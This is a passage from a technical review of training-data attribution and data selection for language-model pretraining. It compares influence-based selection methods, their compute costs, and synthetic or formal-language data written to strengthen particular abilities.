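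Customer-support text about literature was the category that helped most with SocialIQA. Its average score was 16 standard deviations above the mean for all categories, but on the other three benchmarks it was 2 to 7 standard deviations below it. According to Matlin and colleagues, these documents are short, averaging 245 words, and contain a lot of dialogue and words such as "I" and "you". This might partly explain why they help with questions about people, but other explanations are possible. Half of the 20 best categories for SocialIQA consisted of longer explanatory text, and creative writing had almost no effect.

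Such an extreme value could distort the comparison. Because the scores are standardised, their squares add up to 576 over all the categories, and this category contributes 16² = 256, or 44 per cent. Without it, SocialIQA's correlations with the other benchmarks would rise to about 0.35 to 0.37, still far below those among the other three. SocialIQA's profile is therefore unusual even without this category.

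The averages also don't show how much each category contributed to the model. The researchers sampled about the same number of documents from nearly every category, but the largest category in the real corpus is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest. Suppose one category has 10,000 documents with an average score of 5, and another has 10 million with an average of 0.1. The small category's average is fifty times as high, but its scores add up to 50,000, while the large category's add up to a million. The map still suggests which text would be efficient to add.

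For each topic, Matlin and colleagues tested the scores by making one copy of the model unlearn the highest-scoring documents and another unlearn random documents from the same topic. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), a website with the study's data, gives the numbers as 200 high-scoring documents and 1,000 random ones. Three runs for each of the 24 topics produced 72 comparisons per benchmark. The table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the model lost after unlearning the high-scoring documents than after unlearning the random ones.

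| Benchmark | Median extra loss | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores clearly identified documents that mattered for SocialIQA, even with a fifth as many documents. There was little or no effect on the other three benchmarks, and on ARC-Challenge the random documents did slightly more damage. It is therefore hard to know how much to trust the map for those three, but the claim that SocialIQA is different depends on that part of the map.

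The test also compares documents within a topic, while the map compares topics. The test therefore supports the claim that some literary texts matter more than others for SocialIQA, but not that literature matters more than science. Unlearning is weak evidence in any case, for the reasons Matlin and colleagues give in their position paper. They repeated the study on two other open models of the same size with different corpora. The extra damage appeared again, but the map was different, so the list of useful categories may describe Dolma3, OLMo3's corpus, more than social reasoning in general.

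A social benchmark may also partly measure a habit tied to particular words. Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave 17 open models short stories in which someone moves an object, and asked where another character believes it is. Using the word "thinks" in the question made models more accurate when the character had missed the move, and less accurate when the character had seen it. This may be because people often write "Alex thinks" when Alex is wrong, so the word suggests a mistaken belief.

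Larger models did better on the stories with a false belief but worse on those with a true one, which fits this explanation. Kouwenhoven and colleagues didn't trace the pattern to documents, but their results make a trace easier to design. One could score documents by how much they raise the probability of the wrong location after "thinks" when the character saw the move, then check whether the top documents describe many mistaken beliefs.

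### Recognisable documents and diffuse support

In some of these traces, a person can tell why a top document is relevant, because it gives the height of Everest, the formula for a slope or a sentence beside its translation. In others, such as those for social reasoning, the best available description of the top documents is a broad kind of text. A document that is easy to recognise as relevant may still account for little of the total influence, so this difference doesn't show that a few documents support the first group of abilities and a great many support the second.

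Ruis and colleagues found that documents usually had less influence per nat on mathematical answers than on factual ones, especially in the larger model. Total influence also varied less between mathematical questions than between factual ones. For a factual question, it depends heavily on whether the sample includes one of the few relevant pages, whereas any large sample will include some relevant mathematics. Both results suggest that mathematical answers depend less on particular documents.

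The distribution of influence within each ranking complicates this. Near the top, the score of the document at rank $r$ roughly followed a power law:

$$I(r) \approx C\,r^{-s}$$

A larger $s$ means that the top documents account for more of the total positive influence. Suppose 2.5 million documents have positive scores and the power law holds for all of them. The top 500 would then account for about 1.4 per cent of the positive influence if $s = 0.5$, and about 7 per cent if $s = 0.7$. In the larger model, $s$ was slightly higher for mathematical questions than for factual ones, so the influence on mathematical questions was more concentrated, although there was less of it.

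Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over many documents. They also warn that the difference could be noise, since the top document for the question with the steepest curve was unrelated to it.

The comparison with text search showed that many of the documents that most influence a factual answer don't state the fact, so factual recall depends on more than a few pages that do. Results also varied within grammar. In the filtering experiments, the models depended heavily on the removed sentences for reflexives, but much less for "there" with quantifiers.

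A researcher can test an explanation by filtering out the relevant documents if they are as easy to recognise as translation pairs. But if thousands of loosely related documents support an ability, deleting the few hundred ranked highest may have no measurable effect. Changing the share of a whole kind of text in the training data is then a better test.

All the models studied with influence scores are small by current standards. The two largest, studied by Grosse and colleagues and by Ruis and colleagues, have 52 billion and 35 billion parameters, and the social-reasoning study used models of about 7 billion. The largest open models now have a trillion parameters or more, about 20 times as many as the largest model traced, though they use only some of these parameters for each token. Most leading developers don't publish the size of their models.

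As models grow, the documents that influence an output become more abstractly related to it. If this trend continues, the documents behind a current model's reasoning may be harder to recognise than a page on calculating slopes. Current models also solve far harder problems than two-step arithmetic, and developers train them extensively for reasoning after pretraining, which none of these traces covers.

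## Selecting existing documents to strengthen an ability

The obvious way to use a trace's ranking of documents is to train the next model, or the rest of the current run, on more of the highest-ranked text. Developers already filter web text with rules that need no influence scores and usually take much less compute. A selector based on influence has to outperform those rules by enough to justify the compute it uses. Most such selectors are designed to improve general benchmark performance, so there is less evidence on strengthening one chosen ability.

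### From scores to a training set

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a target measure, such as the loss on examples of the ability, and set aside other examples for the final test.
2. Compute influence scores for a sample of the pool, meaning all the documents available for training.
3. Train a small model to predict a document's score from its text.
4. Apply the small model to the whole pool.
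5. Choose the training set, taking care not to fill it with documents that all teach the same thing.
6. Train on it, and compare the result with a model trained on the same number of random tokens from the pool.

Some researchers skip the predictor and score the whole pool with a small proxy model instead.

The fifth step matters because the highest-scoring documents may overlap. In the fine-tuning experiment by Heo and colleagues, the examples with the highest individual scores did worse than random ones. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, deal with this by adding noise to the predicted score $\Theta(z)$ of each document. They keep the $k$ documents with the highest values of

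$$\frac{\Theta(z)}{\tau} - \ln(-\ln u_z)$$

where $u_z$ is a random number between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to drawing documents one at a time with probabilities proportional to $e^{\Theta(z)/\tau}$. At a temperature $\tau$ of 1, a document whose score is higher by 1 has 2.7 times the chance of coming next. The noise lets in documents from further down the list, but it doesn't detect duplicates.

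### Choosing text for reading and trivia

In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) look for the $k$ training documents that would give a model the lowest loss on a target. Trying every subset is impossible, so they assume that each document changes the loss by a fixed amount, whatever else is in the training set. Under this assumption, the best subset is the $k$ documents with the highest influence scores.

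Their pool was the English part of C4, a cleaned web crawl, split into 217 million slices of 1,024 tokens. They trained four proxy models with 125 million parameters each and scored every slice with *TRAK*, averaging over the four models.

The first experiments selected text for one target at a time: questions about a Wikipedia passage (SQuAD), trivia questions (Jeopardy), predicting the last word of a story passage (LAMBADA) and simple algorithm problems. On all four, models of 125 million parameters trained on the selected text did as well as a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained on random text with ten times the compute. The benefit shrank as the selection included more lower-ranked slices. Training on the lowest-ranked slices for SQuAD was much worse than training on random ones, so low scores were informative as well as high ones.

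The selected text often looked unpromising. For SQuAD, it included an advertisement for leather sofas and a dictionary entry followed by nearly identical nonsense sentences. Both contain something like a question or a definition, but neither resembles the Wikipedia passages in SQuAD. Questions and answers were common in both the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked slices, so someone who read only the top of the list and added more question-and-answer text might include some of the most harmful text along with the most helpful.

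Engstrom and colleagues then selected text for SQuAD, Jeopardy and LAMBADA together and tested larger models on 15 other benchmarks. They trained the models with 1.3 billion parameters on 26 billion tokens and the model with 1.8 billion parameters on 37 billion tokens, which takes twice the compute. The table averages the results over the three benchmarks in each category.

| Category | Selected text, 1.3 billion | Random text, 1.3 billion | Random text, 1.8 billion |
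|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 54.4% | 54.8% | 56.4% |
| Language understanding | 60.5% | 61.2% | 63.1% |
| Reading comprehension | 33.0% | 27.1% | 29.3% |
| Symbolic problems | 9.4% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| World knowledge | 34.3% | 29.7% | 35.4% |
| All 15 benchmarks | 38.3% | 36.3% | 38.3% |

On average, selecting documents improved performance as much as doubling the compute, but nearly all of the gain came from reading comprehension and world knowledge, the categories closest to SQuAD and Jeopardy. In the other three categories, selected text did about as well as random text. The result is therefore better evidence that a developer can choose which abilities to strengthen than that selection improves the data in general.

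Strengthening one ability can weaken another. When Engstrom and colleagues selected training text only to improve performance on the LAMBADA benchmark, a 760-million-parameter model trained on that text had less world knowledge than one trained on random text.

### Updating the scores during training

DsDm computes its scores once, from finished proxy models. Yu and colleagues instead update the scores as the model trains. They use random text for the first 10,000 steps. Then, every 10,000 steps, they take a sample of documents, train the current model for a single step on each one separately, and record how far the loss on LAMBADA falls. They train BERT-base, a small language model, to predict this fall from a document's text, then use it to score the pool and draw 20 per cent of it for the next 10,000 steps.

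They trained models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens from C4 and compared several ways of choosing the text:

- DSIR picks text whose short word sequences have similar frequencies to those in Wikipedia.
- SemDeDup removes text that is close in meaning to other text in the pool.
- QuRating picks text that a model rates as educational, having learned from the judgements of GPT-3.5.
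- LESS ranks text by the cosine between its gradient and the gradient for LAMBADA.

The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks and the total compute for selection and training, in units of $10^{19}$ operations.

| Method | Uses influence | Accuracy, 410 million | Compute | Accuracy, 1 billion | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no | 44.5% | 6.4 | 46.4% | 17.7 |
| DSIR | no | 44.3% | 6.4 | 46.3% | 17.7 |
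| SemDeDup | no | 45.2% | 7.8 | 47.1% | 19.1 |
| QuRating | no | 45.2% | 26.4 | 46.9% | 37.7 |
| LESS | yes | 44.6% | 246.4 | not tested | |
| DsDm | yes | 44.9% | 10.7 | 46.7% | 22.0 |
| MATES | yes | 45.8% | 8.1 | 47.5% | 20.0 |

MATES had the highest average at both sizes, but the differences are small. Yu and colleagues give a standard error of about 1.4 points for each average, which appears to be the mean of the standard errors on the nine benchmarks. If the benchmarks are independent, the standard error is only about 0.45 points for each average and about 0.6 for the difference between two models. The gains over random text, 1.3 and 1.1 points, are then about two standard errors, and the leads over SemDeDup, 0.6 and 0.4 points, are one standard error or less. These estimates don't account for chance differences between training runs. The results therefore don't clearly show that MATES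 beats removing near-duplicates, which needs no influence scores.

DsDm gained only 0.4 and 0.3 points here, compared with 2.0 in its own paper. One likely reason is that Yu and colleagues used only LAMBADA as the target, while the gains in the original experiment were on benchmarks that resemble SQuAD and Jeopardy.

Updating the scores seemed to help. When Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on scores from a single checkpoint, its correlation with the measured effects stayed below 0.5. With regular updates, it reached about 0.7 by step 40,000, and the model did better on the benchmarks, especially early in training. The ranks of individual documents also changed a lot. Among 80,000 sampled texts, a passage about an American football match fell from second at step 20,000 to about 23,000th at step 30,000. The highest-scoring texts seemed to shift from stories to encyclopedia pages and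 then to academic material. By step 40,000, the second-highest text was a garbled page about forklift training. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model was by then learning rarer knowledge, but the page reads like spam, and its high rank could be noise in the scores.

They also tried other targets for the last stage of training, this time sampling text by its measured effects instead of its predicted ones. Selecting for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, gave at best 43.0 per cent on that benchmark, compared with 42.2 per cent when the target was LAMBADA, a difference within the standard error. Selecting for FLAN, a broad collection of tasks written as instructions, raised ARC-Easy accuracy to 45.1 per cent but lowered accuracy on a set of yes/no questions from 59.1 to 56.2 per cent. So the best target for strengthening an ability may not be the benchmark that measures it.

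MATES adds up the effects of single documents as if each contributed independently, a limitation that Yu and colleagues acknowledge. A successor, *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), models the influence of groups of documents instead. *Influence-Driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-Training on Limited Data* (Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) tests using an influence ranking to set the order in which a model trains on documents. Matlin and colleagues report that using influence to select, mix or order training data has so far produced both gains and losses, depending on the policy.

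### Changing the shares of whole categories

A developer can also change how much of each kind of text goes into the mixture instead of choosing individual documents. In *TiKMiX*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) sorted a web corpus into 26 subject areas and estimated each area's influence on a set of benchmarks. To do this, they added up the gradients of a sample of text from the area, then applied the curvature correction once to the total.

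They present this as a way to capture interactions that a sum of separate scores would miss. But their formula is

$$\nabla f^\top H^{-1} \sum_{z \in S} \nabla L(z) = \sum_{z \in S} \nabla f^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

with the sign set so that positive means helpful. The two sides are equal, so the group's influence is exactly the sum of its members' scores. The method saves a great deal of computation, but it doesn't address the problem that Heo and colleagues' correction for overlap is meant to solve.

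Suppose $w_j$ is the share of area $j$ in the mixture, and $\hat P_i$ is the mixture's total influence on benchmark $i$, rescaled so that benchmarks are comparable. The simpler version, TiKMiX-D, chooses the shares that minimise

$$\text{std}(\hat P) - \sum_i \hat P_i + \sum_j w_j \log w_j$$

The first term penalises mixtures that help some benchmarks much more than others, the middle term favours mixtures with a high total influence, and the last penalises relying on a few areas. The new mixture must also have at least as much estimated influence on every benchmark as the old one.

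The other version, TiKMiX-M, estimates the influence of many mixtures near this solution, fits a regression model to the results, and searches for the mixture with the highest predicted influence. Wang and colleagues intend the regression to pick up interactions between areas. It is unclear where these interactions would come from, since under their formula the influence of a mixture is also a weighted sum, unless the curvature changes with the mixture.

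Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. The paper describes the schedule inconsistently, both as a single change of mixture after 500 billion tokens and as a change every 200 billion. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 45.5 per cent for TiKMiX-D and 45.9 per cent for TiKMiX-M. The best earlier methods, including RegMix, scored 43.9 per cent. RegMix trains many small models on different mixtures and predicts the best mixture from their results. Two related sets of school science questions account for more than half of TiKMiX-M's lead over RegMix. On the four benchmarks that Wang and colleagues chose to test generalisation, its lead was 1.5 points.

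The comparison may make TiKMiX look slightly better than it is, because the researchers took at least one rival method's mixture from its original paper and rescaled it to fit their own subject areas. They supported the method more directly by training a model on each of ten mixtures for 500 billion tokens. The correlation between a mixture's estimated influence and its average benchmark score was 0.79. With only ten mixtures, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.95, so the influence estimate is useful but its accuracy is uncertain.

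### Rules without influence scores

The most common alternative is a quality classifier. It learns to distinguish a trusted source, such as Wikipedia and books, from ordinary web pages, and the developer keeps pages that resemble the trusted source. The developers of GPT-3 and PaLM used this method. In the version that Engstrom and colleagues tested, a page that the classifier gives a probability $p$ of being from the trusted source stays in the corpus with probability

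$$(2-p)^{-12}$$

This is 89 per cent for $p = 0.99$, 32 per cent for 0.9 and less than 1 per cent for 0.5. The randomness preserves some variety, as the noise does in MATES.

On the 15 benchmarks in their main experiment, models with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 35.6 per cent with the classifier's selection and 35.2 per cent with DSIR's, slightly below the 36.3 per cent for random text. These methods were selecting text that resembled Wikipedia and books, while DsDm was aiming at test questions, so Engstrom and colleagues also gave them DsDm's three targets. They still did no better than random text. Matlin and colleagues cite a similar result, in which researchers used off-the-shelf embeddings to find text close to a target and did no better than random selection.

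Quality filters may still be useful. C4 had already been cleaned, so the classifier had little obvious rubbish left to remove. Such a filter may be good at rejecting spam but poor at ranking what remains, as the title of a study by Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), *Removing Noise, Not Finding Gold*, suggests. Matlin and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a classifier's quality scores can diverge from how much a text lowers the loss on the reference text.

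Two newer methods select text using the results of existing models instead of the text's appearance. In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2025) look for candidate websites where models with lower loss on the site's text also tend to score higher on a benchmark. In *Predictive Data Selection* (2025), Shum, Huang and colleagues apply a similar idea to documents, then train a small classifier to recognise the useful ones. Neither method requires gradients, and both can target an ability if it has a benchmark on which existing models' scores vary enough. But a correlation across models can also arise because good models happen to share a developer, a corpus or a style of training, so these methods need the same retraining tests as an influence ranking.

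### When the selected text runs out

Filtering leaves less text, which becomes a problem when training is long enough to repeat that text many times. Suppose a pool holds 100 billion tokens and a filter keeps the best 10 billion. Training on 20 billion tokens covers the filtered text twice, which may well be better than covering a random fifth of the pool once. Training on 400 billion tokens covers the filtered text 40 times or the whole pool four times, and after 40 passes a model has little left to learn from the filtered text.

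According to Matlin and colleagues, several studies have found that unfiltered text can overtake filtered text when the pool is limited in size, with models of up to 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the latest, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) by Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, this happened once training had exhausted the smaller, filtered set.

In the experiments with 125-million-parameter models, Engstrom and colleagues found that repeating the highest-ranked slices worked better than training once on more of the lower-ranked ones. This doesn't contradict the later result, because their models trained on the equivalent of only 12 per cent of the pool. The best size for a selection depends on how long the model will train, so a cut-off that worked in a small experiment may be too strict for a full run.

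### Counting the cost of selection

A fair comparison gives every method the same total compute, including the compute used to choose documents, because a developer could instead use it to train for longer.

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, chosen from a pool of 100 billion, takes $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations at 6 operations per parameter per token. The figures in this table are calculated, not measured. The last column shows how many randomly chosen tokens the same model could train on with the same total number of operations.

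| Way of scoring the pool | Operations for scoring | Share of training | Random tokens for the same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients from the model itself | $6 \times 10^{20}$ | 333% | 130 billion |
| Gradients from a proxy with 70 million parameters | $4.2 \times 10^{19}$ | 23% | 37 billion |
| Gradients from the model for 1% of the pool, then a predictor with 110 million parameters | $2.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 16% | 35 billion |

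Scoring the pool with the model itself makes little sense for a single run, since the developer could train on the entire pool with the same compute. A small proxy reduces the compute enough to make scoring practical, provided it scores documents much as the larger model would. Training the proxy on 30 billion tokens would add another 7 per cent. The predictor in the last row only runs forward passes, at 2 operations per parameter per token, but still accounts for most of that method's compute.

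DsDm looks much less favourable by this measure. Engstrom and colleagues count 1.2 billion forward and backward passes through a proxy model for selection, about three-quarters of them for scoring and the rest for training the four proxies. That is about $9 \times 10^{20}$ operations, compared with $2 \times 10^{20}$ for training the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The random-text model that matched it used twice that training compute, while selection and training together used more than five times as much. A fair comparison at equal total compute would be with a random-text model of about 3 billion parameters.

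Engstrom and colleagues reply that the scores are reusable and that the compute needed to produce them doesn't grow with the final model. If selection really is as good as doubling the training compute, it would save as much compute as the scoring used after five models of this size, or after a single run with about 2.8 billion parameters and 55 billion tokens. For much larger models, scoring would take a negligible share of the compute. However, 55 billion tokens is a quarter of the pool, twice the share that the 1.3-billion-parameter model used, and the benefit fell as the selection grew. Larger models would need a larger pool, which would take more compute to score.

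MATES passes the test against random text more easily. Selection took 22 per cent of the total compute for the smaller model and 12 per cent for the larger one. Yu and colleagues report that the larger model matched random selection with 43 per cent as much total compute, including selection. But SemDeDup took slightly less compute and did almost as well. QuRating needed $2 \times 10^{20}$ operations to rate the text, more than the training needed, but a developer can reuse the ratings because they don't depend on the model being trained. With MATES, the developer has to repeat the measurements and predictions in every run.

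TiKMiX-D needed only 100 million tokens to estimate influence, because it has to make the estimate for 26 areas instead of millions of documents. This matters more than the saving in compute that Wang and colleagues emphasise. TiKMiX-D's selection uses 20 per cent of the compute that RegMix's does, but both use little compared with training, which takes about $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Selection is 0.01 per cent of that for TiKMiX-D and 0.06 per cent for RegMix.

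### From a ranking to a reusable rule

If attribution showed what makes certain documents useful, a developer could write a rule to find similar ones in another corpus without computing more gradients. Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should help pretraining more by identifying such properties than by improving a single run. A ranking is useful mainly in the run that produced it, while a property such as "explains each step before giving the result" could be used in many runs. Matlin and colleagues expect attribution to be worth the computation mainly where broad categories contain documents with opposite effects, or where two explanations of the same ranking would lead a developer to choose different text.

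If the best documents change every 10,000 steps, as the MATES results suggest, a fixed rule for selecting documents may be out of date before the run ends. A rule could specify the stage of training as well as the property to select for, but it would then have to hold at the same stage in other runs. In DsDm, question-and-answer text appeared at both ends of the ranking, so a useful rule would also have to distinguish the helpful examples from the harmful ones, and people might not think of such a rule.

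Matlin and colleagues ran no experiments, but they describe one that could prove them wrong. Researchers would compute influence scores for a model trained on 10 billion tokens, compare the highest- and lowest-scoring text, and turn the most promising difference into a classifier. They would then use the classifier to select 10 billion tokens from a separate pool of 20 billion, and train a 1-billion-parameter model on them. They would compare this method with alternatives including quality classifiers, perplexity-based methods, embedding similarity and changes to the mixture. Each alternative would get extra compute equal to the amount used to discover the selection rule, for more training or for testing more mixtures.

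The rule would succeed if it beat the best competing method on unseen tests of the same ability, over at least three training runs for each method. It would also have to avoid lowering accuracy on other abilities by more than about half a point or raising perplexity by more than 1 per cent. Failure on two different abilities would refute their position at that scale.

This test is perhaps too severe for a rule meant for many runs. Computing gradients for 10 billion tokens at ten checkpoints of a model with 1 billion parameters takes $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, ten times as many as the final training run. The competing models could therefore train on 110 billion tokens, more than five passes through the new pool, while the model using the rule trains on 10 billion. A rule could easily lose this comparison even if, over twenty runs, it would save as much compute as its discovery took. Using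 a smaller model and fewer checkpoints for discovery would reduce this disadvantage, as would dividing the compute used for discovery by the number of runs that will actually use the rule.

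## Writing new documents to strengthen an ability

Once developers know which trait makes certain documents useful, they can stop searching the pool for more and have a program or a language model write new documents that share the trait but differ in everything else. If training on these also strengthens the ability, the trait was probably what made the original documents useful, rather than some other feature they had.

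Chen and colleagues wrote new documents to strengthen induction heads, starting from the samples their trace ranked highest. Most other attempts start from a hypothesis about which structure helps and don't use a trace.

### From influential samples to programs that write text

The method of Chen and colleagues has three steps:

1. Take the 2,000 samples with the most influence on the main induction head of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model while that head was forming.
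2. Give them in batches to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, and ask it to ignore the subject matter and describe the fixed structure of each text as a template with fields to fill in. This produced about 900 different templates.
3. Ask DeepSeek-V3 to write a Python program for each template that fills the fields with new values and repeats the pattern until the text is long enough.

A template for the XML file of colour settings might keep the tags and leave fields for a colour name and a random string. The program could then write thousands of files that differ only in those fields.

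The researchers inserted this text into the training of four Pythia models shortly before or during the period when induction heads form. The score in the table is the average share of attention a head gives to the correct earlier token when a random sequence repeats.

| Model trained | Model traced | Score without new text | Score with new text | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 14 million | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
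| 31 million | 14 million | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70 million | 14 million | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160 million | 14 million | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |
| 160 million | 160 million | 0.508 | 0.521 | 2.6% |

The score rose by about 0.05 at every model size when the text was based on the smallest model, although the researchers inserted 100,000 samples for the smallest model, 20,000 for the next two and 10,000 for the largest. Random samples had little effect in their other tests, so extra training alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

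For the largest model, text based on a trace of the 14-million-parameter model worked almost four times as well as text based on a trace of the largest model itself. Tracing the small model also took a quarter of the GPU time, 11.6 hours compared with 47.3. Chen and colleagues conclude that the same structures help models of every size. That would explain why the small model's patterns work, but not why they work better. The trace of the larger model may have been less clean, since its heads can take over each other's roles during training. The result also comes from a single comparison, and the difference could come from the templates DeepSeek-V3 happened to write.

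In a separate experiment on the smallest model, Chen and colleagues compared synthetic samples with the highest-scoring natural samples. Synthetic text worked better up to 50,000 samples, but natural text worked better at 100,000. They think the templates had run out of variety. Each of the 900 templates appears about 14 times in 12,500 samples and about 111 times in 100,000. Putting new values in the fields doesn't help much, because the text is supposed to teach structure. The natural samples contain more noise but also more kinds of structure.

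To check for side effects, the researchers measured the loss on Wikipedia text and on answers to factual questions. In three Pythia models, the loss curves were almost the same with and without the new text. This suggests that the new text didn't harm language modelling in general, but it is weaker evidence about facts, because models this small store few facts to begin with.

The head scores may have risen only because the heads formed sooner, not because they will end up stronger. Chen and colleagues compared the scores at the end of the period in which the heads form, and repeating natural samples had made little difference to the heads' final strength. There is no evidence that the synthetic text has a more lasting effect. The largest model had only 160 million parameters, and they measured in-context learning only in the experiments with natural samples, using a score that mainly detects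 copying. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) notes that researchers rarely use knowledge of a model's mechanisms to design pretraining data and then test the result at equal compute.

### Joining paragraphs that share a task

New documents can be built from existing paragraphs. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) did this in *Pre-Training to Learn in Context*, hypothesising that ordinary paragraphs contain hidden tasks. For example, an announcement that a company "is sad to share" a departure gives a model practice at recognising sentiment. A document of many such paragraphs would resemble a prompt with demonstrations.

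They first trained an encoder, a model that turns texts into vectors, on 37 labelled tasks, so that examples of the same task ended up close together. Some training examples combined the wording of one task's prompt with the content of another, which stopped the encoder from relying on phrases such as "Guess the sentiment". Then, for each of 80 million paragraphs from web pages, Wikipedia and books, they found the 20 nearest paragraphs and put as many of them in front of it as would fit within a total of 1,024 tokens.

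They kept a document only if joining the paragraphs made them easier to predict. For paragraphs $z_0, \dots, z_k$ with $n$ tokens in total, the test was

$$s = \frac{\log P(z_k, \dots, z_0) - \sum_{i=0}^{k}\log P(z_i)}{n} > 0$$

If the paragraphs have a total log-probability of −3,000 separately and −2,900 together, and contain 1,000 tokens, $s$ is 0.1 and the document stays.

Gu and colleagues continued training a GPT-2 model with 770 million parameters on these documents, mixed equally with ordinary ones. They tested it on seven classification tasks with four demonstrations each, and on 105 other tasks that require a written answer. They scored the written answers from 0 to 100 by overlap with a reference answer.

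| Text used for further training | Classification accuracy | Score on written answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 34.3 |
| Ordinary documents | 57.2% | 34.6 |
| Examples from labelled tasks | 60.0% | 35.3 |
| Random paragraphs joined | 56.7% | 29.3 |
| BM25 matches joined | 59.2% | 34.5 |
| Paragraphs with similar meanings joined | 59.0% | 35.0 |
| Paragraphs with the same task joined | 64.4% | 37.6 |

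An existing model with 2.7 billion parameters scored 59.9 per cent and 37.3, so the constructed documents made up for a large difference in size. Joining related paragraphs improved classification regardless of how the researchers found them, but grouping them by task helped most. Joining random paragraphs, a control with the same layout but no shared task, lowered the score on written answers.

Most of the gain in classification came from the three sentiment tasks. Compared with training on ordinary documents, accuracy rose from 60.3 to 81.0 per cent on one set of film reviews, but only from 64.5 to 67.7 per cent on news topics. The encoder was not trained on the test sets, but its training apparently included other sentiment tasks, so it may have been especially good at finding paragraphs of this kind.

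The model trained directly on labelled tasks learned some of their surface form. It did well when the possible answers were "Yes" and "No", as in much of its training data, and worse when they were synonyms such as "Correct" and "Wrong". Training on the constructed documents largely avoided this problem because free text has no fixed set of labels. Models trained only on documents with 4, 8 or 16 demonstrations did about equally well with other numbers of demonstrations, so they had learned more than the length of the format.

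Results got worse when constructed text made up too much of the mixture, which Gu and colleagues attributed to biases in the encoder. When they built the documents from a very small collection of paragraphs, further training hurt performance because there were too few paragraphs with the same task to join.

### Training on brackets before language

Other researchers train a new model briefly on artificial sequences that have no meaning, then on natural language as usual. They call the first phase pre-pretraining.

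*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In one, every bracket must close and pairs must nest, as in ([{}]). In another, called shuffle Dyck, every bracket must close but pairs may cross, as in ([{])}. To predict a closing bracket, a model must track which brackets are still open, much as a reader keeps track of a subject until reaching its verb. Hu and colleagues expected a formal language to help if it has this kind of hierarchical structure and if transformers can learn a rule for it that extends to longer strings.

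They trained models with 160 million parameters on 665 million tokens of web text. Shuffle Dyck lowered the final loss most, with only 500 steps (about 30 million tokens) of brackets. A language in which the second half of each string copies the first, as in 123123, did not lower the loss, no matter how long the models trained on it. Training on copying was therefore not enough to make the models learn natural language faster, but repetitive text may have a different effect when it is mixed with ordinary documents.

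Several controls suggest that the rule that every bracket has to close matters in itself. Starting with random strings raised the final loss, and starting with natural text helped less than starting with brackets. Hu and colleagues also generated strings without the rule, in which single tokens, pairs or triples occurred about as often as in shuffle Dyck. All three versions were worse than the original, though the one that matched triples came closest.

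The researchers later switched off half of the attention heads. The model performed better on natural language when they kept the heads that mattered most for the brackets than when they kept random ones, so it had evidently reused some of what it learned from the brackets. But training on brackets for too long harmed the model, and even the best amount lowered its accuracy on some types of grammar question.

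A model with 1 billion parameters needed 1.63 billion tokens of web text to reach a certain loss. When it started with 30 million tokens of shuffle Dyck, it needed only 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33 per cent fewer. However, according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), the final loss was only about 0.6 per cent lower. The reduction in tokens looks larger because the loss falls slowly by then, so even a small improvement takes hundreds of millions of tokens of ordinary training. The run was also short compared with those of the original Pythia models, which trained on about 300 billion tokens.

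Simple algorithms can also generate such data. *Procedural Pretraining* used tasks such as sorting a random sequence, removing its duplicates or merging two sequences. With 2.1 million tokens of this data, models reached the usual loss using only 55 per cent of the web text or 67 per cent of the code they would otherwise need. For informal mathematics, they needed 86 per cent of the text and 10.4 million tokens of the algorithmic data.

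Different tasks improved different skills. In very small models, training on bracket sequences raised accuracy from about 10 to 98 per cent at retrieving an item from a long list, while training on a binary pattern that evolves by a fixed rule helped most with one form of addition. The benefit of the best-performing task disappeared when the researchers shuffled the tokens within its sequences.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated grids of cells that a small neural network with random parameters updates step by step. They report that training first on 164 million tokens of this data improved language modelling by up to 6 per cent in models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters, and helped more than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of natural text.

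Most of these results concern loss on ordinary text rather than a chosen ability. Baherwani and colleagues tested three abilities separately after pre-pretraining on brackets or cellular automata. Models tended to learn two of them sooner: repeating a sequence and working out who receives something in a sentence with two names. They did not learn to complete patterns sooner. The sample was small, but the results suggest that data that speeds up learning in general may not help with the ability a developer wants.

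### Whether the early advantage lasts

After the artificial phase, a model is trained on a much larger amount of natural text, which may undo the benefit. Two recent studies report conflicting results on whether it does.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of natural text. It reports that the benefits persisted, saving at least 21 billion tokens for models with 3 billion parameters, though the benefit was smaller at 7 billion. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* reports that models gradually lose what they learned from artificial data once they start training on natural language. It also reports that even when natural text was scarce, repeating it was more useful than training on any of the artificial data tested.

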